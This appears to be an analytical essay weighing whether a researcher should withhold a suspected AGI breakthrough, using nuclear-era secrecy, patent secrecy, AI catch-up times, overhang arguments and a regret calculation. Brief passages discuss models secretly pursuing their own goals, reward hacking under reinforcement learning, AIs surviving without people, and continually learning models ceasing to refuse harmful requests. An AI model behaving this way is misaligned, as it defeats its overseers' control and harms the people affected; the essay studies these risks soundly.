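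In their account, the Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found boron in Bothe's kind of graphite by April 1941, only three months after the experiment. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

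If Park and colleagues are right, this was a bottleneck case. The Germans soon learned that impurities explained part of Bothe's result, but they still couldn't make graphite pure enough for a reactor. If Fermi had published his number, they would have learned that a graphite reactor was possible in principle, but they would still have lacked the graphite to build one.

Fermi's silence might still have had some effect. His value was 3.0 millibarns, which Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939, and seeing the two agree might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite sooner. A manager at Siemens later claimed that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. Weart adds that Soviet and British scientists also neglected carbon, which Germany's shortage of coke can't explain. Szilard could have known almost none of this in 1940. Given what he did know, asking Fermi to keep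 quiet was a sensible bet, even if it may not have delayed the Germans.

The same history shows that two separated programmes can take similar steps at nearly the same time. In January 1941, less than a month apart, Fermi and Bothe each burned a sample of graphite and found that the ash absorbed far fewer neutrons than the impurities should have. Szilard and Hanle suspected that boron had escaped as vapour during burning, while Bothe and an American industrial physicist thought this unlikely. Weart lists groups in four countries that had concluded by February 1940 that a reactor would work if someone could find a suitable moderator.

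Weart credits one of the most important ideas to one person, Louis Turner of Princeton, who worked out in May 1940 that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself split. That element, plutonium, was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But two physicists at Berkeley then published evidence for the first step of the process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission, which shows that people can reveal part of a secret without knowing it. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route in a secret German report.

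### What the missing papers revealed

By the end of 1940 American physicists were withholding nearly everything important about fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through the journals in 1942 and noticed that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the other powers must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should work on one too.

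The missing papers that prompted Flerov's letter probably only strengthened a case that others were already making. The Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov had written to the defence commissar in February 1941, urging military use of atomic energy and citing research mostly published abroad. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British project by late 1941.

Flerov noticed the silence because journals had been publishing many fission papers and then stopped publishing them. Nobody is likely to notice that one researcher hasn't written one post. But if twenty well-known critics of language models went quiet in the same spring, people at the labs might well wonder what the critics had found.

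### Secret patents

The atomic bomb is an unusual case, but the American patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. An inventor who broke an order could face two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the way the programme ended to study the effects of secrecy.

The government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had typically stayed secret for years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and filing year, and checked whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Comparing all secret patents with all ordinary ones would be misleading, because the office chose important inventions to keep secret.

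Among inventors without government research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Relative to ordinary patents, secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. People still built on the secret ideas, but later than they otherwise would have.

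He also followed 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. Words from the secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders ended. Almost none of these words appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 or 1946.

This is good evidence that secrecy can keep an idea from spreading for several years, and that people build less on it in the meantime. It is weaker evidence about independent discovery, because a rival who invented the same device would probably have given it a different name, and Gross's word count would have missed it. The programme also had the force of law and silenced thousands of inventors at once, whereas a researcher who keeps one idea to herself can't stop anyone else from publishing it.

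### How quickly AI researchers catch up

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a recent example of how long an advantage lasts in AI. OpenAI released a preview of it in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, 130 days later. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

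DeepSeek took those four months to match something it knew was possible, and it was well prepared, having described its reinforcement-learning method in February 2024, before o1 came out. An idea that nobody has demonstrated should take longer to discover. Reuters reported on Q*, the project behind o1, in November 2023, which suggests that OpenAI was at least 14 months ahead of any open equivalent. Even that interval doesn't measure complete silence, because the Reuters report was based on a leak.

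Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, tries to estimate the wait for something bigger. He lists the landmark discoveries behind today's chatbots:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- step-by-step reasoning in 2024

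He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. If nobody has replaced the transformer in *a* years, the chance that nobody will in the next *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and 25 per cent within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, it gives a 50 per cent chance within 16 years and 25 per cent within about five.

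Alexander wants to change the minds of people who think AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. But a researcher deciding whether to stay silent may conclude from his numbers that her silence could delay AGI by a long time, if her mechanism really leads to the next transformer and others have only an even chance of finding an equivalent within nine years. The numbers are very rough, because the second and third discoveries on his list came 43 years apart and the last two came two years apart, and he chose the list knowing how things turned out. He also expects the growing number of AI researchers to make the next wait shorter than Lindy's law predicts.

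His other argument suggests a much shorter wait. He says labs have little reason to risk money on something new while scaling keeps working. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals and then carry on. In the model, r stays low until language models stall and then rises sharply. He thinks labs could also use a new idea faster than before. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up, and labs now have the computers ready.

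This is persuasive if the answer already exists somewhere, but Byrnes thinks it doesn't. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects the missing idea to resemble the learning algorithm of the human cortex. After decades of effort and billions of dollars, neuroscientists still have dozens of conflicting theories of how that algorithm works. He adds that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still be very hard to find. For example, he notes that the eventual proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might turn out to be elegant, yet no one has found it despite a long-standing $1 million prize.

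Once the new approach does anything impressive, however, Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He thinks it would come even faster if more people learned how the approach worked. On his view, nearly all the delay that silence can cause comes before anyone demonstrates impressive results.

### AI systems as researchers

These estimates all assume that people do the searching, but AI systems could raise r even if no new groups join the search. Suppose they double it every year. If r starts at 0.5, the time by which somebody has an even chance of finding the mechanism falls from about 17 months to a year. If it starts at 0.05, that time falls from 14 years to less than three and a half. Automation at this pace would therefore remove most of the delay for the ideas that silence would otherwise have kept hidden longest.

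Labs report that their models already do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still decide what is worth researching.

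These figures measure how much work the systems do, which may have little to do with how often they find new ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, like programming libraries and search engines, but doubts that they will find the new paradigm by themselves.

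If he is right, AI systems will speed up the search for some mechanisms much more than others. A lab that already suspects a particular weakness in training could have agents run 1,000 experiments to find its cause, so a researcher who kept that cause secret might delay its discovery by only weeks. Her silence could delay it by years if finding the cause requires asking a question nobody has thought to give the agents.

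## Whether a later breakthrough is a safer one

A researcher's silence may delay a breakthrough by a few weeks or by several years. The delay makes people safer only if they use it well and the breakthrough doesn't become more dangerous in the meantime.

### What the extra years are for

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for delay in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He says safety research takes time, and if developers don't have enough of it at each stage of AI development, what they build next could destroy humanity. He would use most of the extra time for alignment research and have AI systems do much of the work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Governments could also prepare for other dangers in that time, such as engineered pandemics.

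During a delay, people go on dying of other causes and humanity stays exposed to other catastrophes. Carlsmith estimates that a delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

His estimate assumes that everyone slows down together and starts again sensibly. But a researcher who stays silent holds back only one idea, while chips and language models keep improving. Byrnes compares faster AGI to making alignment researchers hibernate, which similarly assumes that the final stage before AGI will be just as long if it comes later. People who worry about overhangs think it will be shorter.

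### How waiting could enlarge the jump

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading labs could quickly improve their systems, especially by using more computing power, if they wanted to and were allowed to. Limiting computing power leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit, and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it.

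Silence about an idea can easily end suddenly, because everyone can read the idea once somebody publishes it, whereas a government could raise a limit on computing power in steps. It is harder to say whether progress would then catch up to where earlier publication would have taken it. Labs could move their chips to a new method within days, but they might still need years of experiments that they could have started sooner.

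There is little historical evidence of overhangs. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives the short answer "No". In the comments, its writer added that tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang in the American navy between the world wars, and perhaps in the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. Warships take years to build, so this record may understate how fast AI developers could use accumulated resources.

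Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, argued for starting capabilities research early. He had given up research on AI strategy because his conclusions depended on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew, and he thought alignment researchers had the same problem. Capabilities research would probably go more slowly now than in a future with more computing power and a better understanding of the brain, so doing it now would give people longer to study the kind of AI that matters. One of his examples was Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that was experimenting on language models and would have had less time to do so if deep learning had arrived later and developed faster.

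A commenter framed this as a choice between ten years of work with the right kind of AI visible only in the last two, and six years with it visible throughout. If a year of work with that AI visible is worth *k* years without it, the first option is worth 8 + 2*k* years and the second is worth 6*k*. The shorter period is better if *k* is greater than two.

Another commenter preferred more time, because programmes that train safety researchers need years to find out what works, and their graduates then need time to build careers. The commenter also thought Sotala's argument had been stronger before powerful language models existed, since researchers now had plenty to study. Having these models to study is less reassuring to someone who believes they are the wrong kind of AI.

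Byrnes replied to Sotala that the argument works only if starting early makes AGI arrive more gradually. That would require something other than missing ideas to slow the final stage today but not later. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but Byrnes thinks there is already enough of it for superhuman AI once somebody finds the right algorithm, so waiting adds little to the existing overhang. He could think only of small bottlenecks, such as imperfect software for programming chips, that might add a few months of delay today and a few weeks in ten years.

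This is a good answer about training an AGI, but a later AGI would also have more chips to run copies of itself on. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects enough chips to exist for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which he thinks would make it easier for the AIs to survive without people. If the number of chips doubled every year, a five-year delay would multiply the possible copies by 32, even if one chip had been enough for training all along.

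### Christiano's argument for early, visible agents

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) made a different case against holding back. He had helped to start ARC Evals, the team that became METR, and was encouraging it to publish more about language-model agents, which are language models inside software that lets them take a series of actions towards a goal. He wanted the team to share test results and discuss agents' strengths and weaknesses frankly, even if this also revealed small improvements in their design.

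The agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, divided a task into steps written in ordinary language. At each step the model chose an action that a person would probably approve of, and people could read its choice. Christiano argued that better agent design would let developers reach any given level of ability with a weaker model, so people could read more of the system's reasoning. He also thought a weaker model was less likely to secretly pursue its own goals.

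He worried that if companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder", and a small later investment could set off a large jump in capabilities. He thought humanity would have been safer if it had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because scaling up from there would have been much harder and further progress would have been easier to regulate.

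Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day now by improving agents would slow it by half a day later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments respond to what AI can visibly do. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now, and he was ambivalent about speeding up agents. His case for publishing rested more on improving public understanding of AI, and he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of this were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

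He thought that progress gives time back only in neglected areas, because investment there can grow quickly later. If all AI research moved forward by a day, AGI would arrive a day earlier. A mechanism nobody is working on could be such an area, but it differs from the information he wanted to share. One reader took the post to mean that test results and better prompts are fine to publish, but techniques for training the underlying model are not. By that rule, the researcher could publish the failure she has observed but should withhold a mechanism that points to a new way of training.

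Agents have changed a good deal since 2023. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) describes agents that keep their memories outside the model, in notes, files and summaries that people can still read. Better software around a model still helps too, as Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro showed.

But labs now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable goals. Christiano had hoped agents could do without such goals, because they encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but that guess has lost much of its support. Developers also train some agents to decide what to keep in the context window and what to discard, which readable software used to do. Training likewise moved step-by-step reasoning from software into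 the model.

His prediction that early investment would slow later progress is harder to check. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which doesn't suggest that developers had used up the easy improvements. But the time horizons might have grown faster still if developers had worked less on agents beforehand.

### An addition to language models

The effect of waiting depends on what the missing idea is. If it is something developers can add to a language model, the computers and customers are already in place, and the size of the jump depends largely on how good the model already is. Lasting memory would have done less for GPT-4 than it would for today's models, which can manage much longer tasks. After each year of silence, developers would be adding the same idea to a stronger model, so Christiano's worry about dry tinder applies well here. But alignment researchers could spend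 that year studying the models that developers would add it to.

### A new kind of AI on a gaming card

Byrnes expects the missing idea to replace language models. He thinks an AI with human-level abilities could learn from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks on about ten data-centre chips.

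Byrnes thinks language models became impressive quickly because they imitate human writing, which also tends to limit them to what people already know. The new AI would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Reaching human level this way would be hard, but going far beyond it would take little extra research. Anyone who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

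On this view, delay would hardly speed up the transition, but it would not help governments much either. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train such an AI, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly. Delay would mainly allow more technical alignment work before the new approach looked important. He thinks people can begin this work now by studying the brain. He doesn't expect much help from the new AIs, because any that could do useful alignment research could more easily invent superintelligence.

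Byrnes's critics expect a worse version of the breakthrough to come first. One thinks somebody will use a large cluster of chips to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition. The same critic estimates that AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, because he thinks it would interfere with learning.

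One critic gives about a 3 per cent chance that a team with fewer than 32 leading chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a better-equipped group builds powerful AI. This estimate is a poor test of Byrnes's view, because he allows up to two years. The critic also gives about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress will occur before AI can fully automate AI research.

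Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, so developers who found the parts one by one should get gradual improvement. Someone replied with a comparison to copying a modern steam engine. The engine developed gradually from cruder machines, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

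If the critics are right about early versions, waiting matters more than Byrnes thinks. He expects training to be so cheap already that falling prices make little difference. A comment under his post put the cost of about a human lifetime's worth of computing at $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 in five years. An early version that needed 1,000 times as much computing would cost $200 million at 2025 prices and $30 million five years later, when many more groups could afford it. People who expect a slower transition than Byrnes does therefore have more reason to worry about an overhang.

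### Learning that changes the weights

Continual learning could fall between these two cases. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that if methods such as Titans and nested learning work at full scale, models could quickly start building up skills over long tasks. The post compares this possible change to the one reinforcement learning brought in late 2024.

Several obstacles could slow it down. Companies keep costs low by serving many users from one set of weights, which they couldn't do if every user's model learned separately. According to the post, the first uses will therefore probably be ones where a company can share a single update among many users. Later, a business might pay for a model that learns its code and internal documents. The largest published Titans model also had only 760 million parameters. One commenter thought the main obstacle was a lack of suitable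 data, because books and PDFs don't show somebody failing, receiving feedback and learning from it. These obstacles would give people more time to react than in Byrnes's scenario.

Continual learning would also undermine some of the preparation. Developers often train a model to behave well and test it before release, assuming its weights will then stay fixed. A model that kept learning might come to classify a harmful request differently and stop refusing it. Alignment researchers who expect this problem can use a delay to work on it. But if the delay comes from keeping the crucial mechanism secret, most of them won't know what to prepare for, and the extra year will be less useful.

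### A year gained and some months lost

Suppose silence delays a breakthrough by 12 months. The transition, from the first impressive results to superintelligence, then takes *s* months less than it would have. If a month during the transition is worth *k* months beforehand, the net gain is

12 − *ks* months of ordinary preparation.

Silence helps when *s* is less than 12/*k*. If transition months are worth twice as much, the delay helps if it shortens the transition by less than six months. If they are worth four times as much, the limit is three months.

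Christiano's figures were for agents, but they show how sensitive the answer is to the amount of time lost later. Suppose later time is worth double. If a one-year delay now loses half a year later, the gain is zero. If it loses no time later, the gain is the full 12 months, and if it loses 0.9 of a year, the result is a loss of 9.6 months. Byrnes's small bottlenecks give a very different answer. If they would add three months to the transition today and three weeks in ten years, each year of waiting shortens the transition by only about a week. The delay would then do harm only if a week of the transition were worth more than a year of earlier work.

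A fixed value of *k* is too simple if the transition is short. One researcher guesses that each doubling of the time between people seeing roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value. On that guess, shortening the period from 24 months to 21 would lose about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of that value, while shortening it from six months to three would lose 0.5 to 1 per cent, about five times as much.

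### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The first working examples of a new approach would be the best evidence about how fast it will develop. If they need large clusters and improve steadily with more computing power, the critics are probably right. Byrnes expects the approach to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so a lack of intermediate results isn't yet evidence against his view. If he is right, the decisive evidence will arrive at most two years before superintelligence.

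The history of language models may help answer this question sooner. One critic says that a 30-page guide could explain their core, yet developers needed many years of research to get this far. Byrnes later looked into that research and concluded that the usual story of progress through countless small improvements is somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he thinks it reflects language models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not share. Researchers could test part of this by training old and new designs on the same data and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

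Alignment work that people did before language models became powerful could be evidence of whether early preparation helps. If researchers still use much of it, more years of work before the next breakthrough should help too. If they have had to start again, Sotala's case for seeing the right kind of AI early is stronger.

For continual learning, a lab could test this directly now by adding the same memory system to models of different strengths. If the stronger models gain much more from it, waiting builds an overhang. The lab could then let the models learn for several weeks and check whether they still refuse harmful requests. It would also find out whether the memory system was worth building into its next product.

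## Costs and regrets of silence if scaling succeeds and if it stalls

Few people outside the labs can run such an experiment, so a researcher with a diagnosis will probably have to choose between silence and publication without knowing whether delay would help. She also doesn't know whether language models will stall, but she can compare the two choices in each case and see how much harm the wrong one could do.

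### If scaling succeeds

If known methods are enough to take language models to AGI, the researcher was wrong about what mattered most. Nobody needed the idea she thought was missing, so withholding her diagnosis didn't reduce risk. Publishing it might have led someone to correct her, and might even have slowed the labs a little if they had believed her.

Publishing a mistaken diagnosis could also have done harm by making people complacent, and a more convincing diagnosis would have done more harm. A legislator who reads that language models are a dead end may drop a bill that the country will soon need. A safety researcher may stop working on language models just before that work becomes urgent.

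The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best-known example of such complacency. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that GPT-4 alarmed people in 2023, when prominent figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. GPT-5 had the opposite effect. The New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether it was hitting a wall. Two days after the release, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong".

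Progress had not stopped. GPT-5 was a very large improvement over GPT-4, as METR's time horizons showed, but journalists were comparing it with rival models only a few months old, and it did not beat all of them at everything.

This episode is weaker evidence against publishing a diagnosis than it may look, because Sacks was reacting to a product and the public mood, not to an account of why language models fall short. Several of his reasons were also unrelated to a stall. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, he pointed out that five American companies kept overtaking one another, so no single model was pulling far ahead. He also liked the spread of cheap open models. Both could be true while AI improves very quickly. His remark that models still need people to prompt them and check their work is closer to a diagnosis, but users already knew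 that.

It is also hard to show that the mood changed policy. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that shortly after Sacks's post, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5 came out, that it expected to resume those sales.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive seem to have little effect on public support for policy. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and the fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*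 (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable.

If earlier dates don't increase public support for action, a diagnosis that implies a later date may not reduce it much. But the experiment was about jobs, not catastrophe, and it took place in March 2024. It also tested ordinary adults, and complacency among a few dozen officials could matter more. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, raises the concern that people who think transformative AI is unlikely may invest too little in safety, but it did not test whether they do.

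Complacency also requires a mistake in reasoning. A reader has to go from "language models will not reach AGI" to "AGI is a long way off", and then to "nobody needs to prepare". *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the first step, because a new approach could come soon. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, rejects the second step in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, saying that even if AGI were 30 years away, a lot of people should be working on it now.

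An author can put both points in her post, but readers may not see both. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's uses than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper updated the article after he complained.

### If scaling stalls

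If language models stall, silence may delay AGI, as the researcher hoped, but other safety researchers will keep preparing for language models to become AGI. Byrnes traces most of his disagreement with them to this expectation. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects would pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. He thinks researchers who focus on language models are far too optimistic when they put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent or less. If he is right, the good behaviour of chatbots gives little reason to expect that kind of AI to be safe.

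Some safety work depends on knowing what language models lack. *My research agenda and work* describes an attempt to predict how developers will add continuous learning and executive function (roughly, the ability to manage one's own thinking) to language models, and what new alignment problems this will cause. Nobody could do that work well if everyone who understood the gaps kept quiet. The writer also accepts that Byrnes's kind of AI might arrive first if language models have certain limitations, so a good diagnosis could change how the writer divides time between the two kinds of AI.

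It is unclear how much work a single diagnosis would redirect. One commenter on an alignment forum agreed that work on language models might be mostly practice, but thought that nearly all the alternatives looked even less productive. A researcher who accepts the diagnosis may therefore keep working on language models. Byrnes has said publicly for years that he expects a different kind of AI, and most of the field still works on language models. Perhaps more people would have switched if he had given all his reasons, but nobody has measured this.

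A stall could also damage the credibility of people who warn about AI. If they have spent years saying AGI is two years away and it doesn't come, legislators may ignore them when somebody finds the idea that scaling was missing. A researcher who expected the stall and kept quiet would have let her colleagues make forecasts she thought were wrong.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He regrets not posting an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, which argued that people who warn of imminent AGI had sped up the race they wanted to slow. He doesn't say, however, that he held it back for safety reasons. He had also been criticising the same forecasts in public for years, so one more essay might have changed little.

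His main complaint is that officials believed the warnings too readily. He thinks the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. By this account the warnings haven't lost credibility yet, though officials can believe a technology is powerful without believing it is dangerous.

### What false alarms do to trust

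Weather forecasters have studied the effects of false alarms more carefully than anyone in AI. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. One group received ordinary advice, in which 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, while a second received more cautious advice, with 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations. The second group trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it, although the effect was moderate.

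Studies of real tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms affect people's behaviour. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the years before 2015 were false alarms, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between actual false alarms and behaviour in the south-eastern United States. People there who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

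Failing to warn can damage trust more than a false alarm does. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière to have been justified, although the feared eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari brought lasting criticism. It adds that people stop complying mainly when they hear each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and that forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty.

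Tornadoes are an imperfect comparison, because residents know that tornadoes exist and may have seen the damage, while nobody has seen an AGI. A legislator who hears one failed forecast therefore has much less reason to take the next one seriously. Still, the volcano evidence suggests that people who worry about AI could protect their credibility by giving probabilities. Stuart Russell already says that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". A doubter who publishes her forecast before the stall can also help, because she can later show that not everyone who feared AGI expected it within two years. She can do this without publishing the mechanism behind her forecast.

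### An illustrative calculation

The following example puts these costs together. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. As before, the researcher gives a stall a 60 per cent chance and, if it happens, gives her mechanism a 30 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is new to the labs, and if it is both right and new, a 30 per cent chance that somebody acts on it. The probability that everything holds is

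h = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0108,

or about one in 93. In that case publication brings AGI forward by one year, which adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The expected cost of publishing is therefore 0.0108 points.

Publishing also lowers the risk by 0.02 points if scaling succeeds, because readers correct her mistake. If scaling stalls, it lowers the risk by 0.05 points, because safety researchers plan for the right kind of AI and their warnings stay credible. For a sense of scale, suppose all safety research together lowers the risk by five points. A post that made this research 1 per cent more effective would then be worth 0.05 points. The expected benefit is

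0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.038 points.

The net gain from publishing is 0.038 − h, or about 0.027 percentage points. That is roughly a 1 in 3,700 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would be a large effect for one post.

The break-even point is h = 0.038. With the same chance of a stall, h reaches that value when the other three chances are about 0.4 each. At 0.7 each, h is 0.206, and silence is better by 0.168 points. A researcher might reasonably be that confident if she has tested her mechanism against its rivals, searched thoroughly for earlier versions, and found a demonstration that a lab could repeat with few resources. Because h is a product, moderate changes in three inputs together make it 19 times larger.

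The result depends just as much on the size of the benefits. If they are a quarter as large as she assumed, the expected benefit is 0.0095 points, and silence is slightly better even with the original h. Her evidence for the 0.05-point benefit is no better than her evidence for the one-point cost.

### The regret table

Expected value averages over all the possible worlds, while regret measures how much worse a choice is than the best one available in the actual world. If scaling succeeds, for example, publishing would have lowered the risk by 0.02 points, so silence has a regret of 0.02 points and publishing has none.

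| World | Probability | Effect of publishing on risk | Regret from publishing | Regret from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling succeeds | 0.400 | 0.02 points lower | 0 | 0.02 |
| Scaling stalls, but the mechanism is wrong, already known or ignored | 0.589 | 0.05 points lower | 0 | 0.05 |
| Scaling stalls, and the mechanism is right, new and acted on | 0.011 | 0.95 points higher | 0.95 | 0 |

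In the last row, publishing loses one point and gains 0.05, for a net loss of 0.95. Publishing can therefore cause up to 0.95 points of regret, and silence at most 0.05.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst regret, regardless of how likely each outcome is. It therefore favours silence here, although publishing has the higher expected value. Publishing is the wrong choice only about once in 93 times, but its regret is then 19 times the worst regret from silence. Weighted by probability, the average regret is 0.010 points for publishing and 0.037 for silence, the same 0.027-point difference as before.

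The rule has some appeal here because decision theorists usually propose it for people who can't assign probabilities, and the researcher's probabilities are little better than guesses. She might also distrust a calculation that justifies a small chance of doing great harm by citing benefits she may have exaggerated.

But the rule would give the same answer if h were one in a billion. On these numbers, it favours silence whenever bringing AGI forward would add more than 0.1 points to the risk. A researcher who followed the rule would almost never publish anything about how AI works, because she could nearly always imagine a lab using it.

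The answer also depends on which worlds she lists. Suppose she adds a row in which scaling stalls and her mechanism is right, new and acted on, but a year's delay raises the risk by one point because of an overhang. Publishing would then lower the risk by 1.05 points, so silence has a regret of 1.05. That is larger than 0.95, so the rule now favours publishing, even if she thinks this world is extremely unlikely.

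If she can't settle on one value of h, she can keep some of the caution and still use what she knows by setting a range, perhaps 0.001 to 0.05. Silence is an expected 0.037 points worse than publishing at the lower end, and publishing is 0.012 points worse than silence at the upper end. A cautious person would publish, because silence is the worse possible mistake. If her upper limit is 0.1, publishing could be 0.062 points worse than silence, and the same reasoning favours silence. A researcher who uses this method therefore has to defend her upper limit, which she can do with evidence about her mechanism and the labs.

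### How other assumptions change the answer

Publishing may increase risk if scaling succeeds, because the complacency it causes could outweigh the benefit of correction. In the original example, publishing breaks even if it raises the risk in that world by 0.048 points. If safety work lowers the risk by five points, persuading people to abandon about 1 per cent of the useful work on language models would be enough to do this. The example counts an effect of the same size as a benefit if scaling stalls, so the researcher can't assume that her post would be influential in that case but harmless if scaling succeeds.

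Her stated confidence therefore matters. If her evidence supports a 60 per cent chance of a stall and readers believe that figure, they will keep preparing for both outcomes. If the post instead persuades them that the chance is 95 per cent, they will prepare too little for the 40 per cent chance she gives to scaling succeeding.

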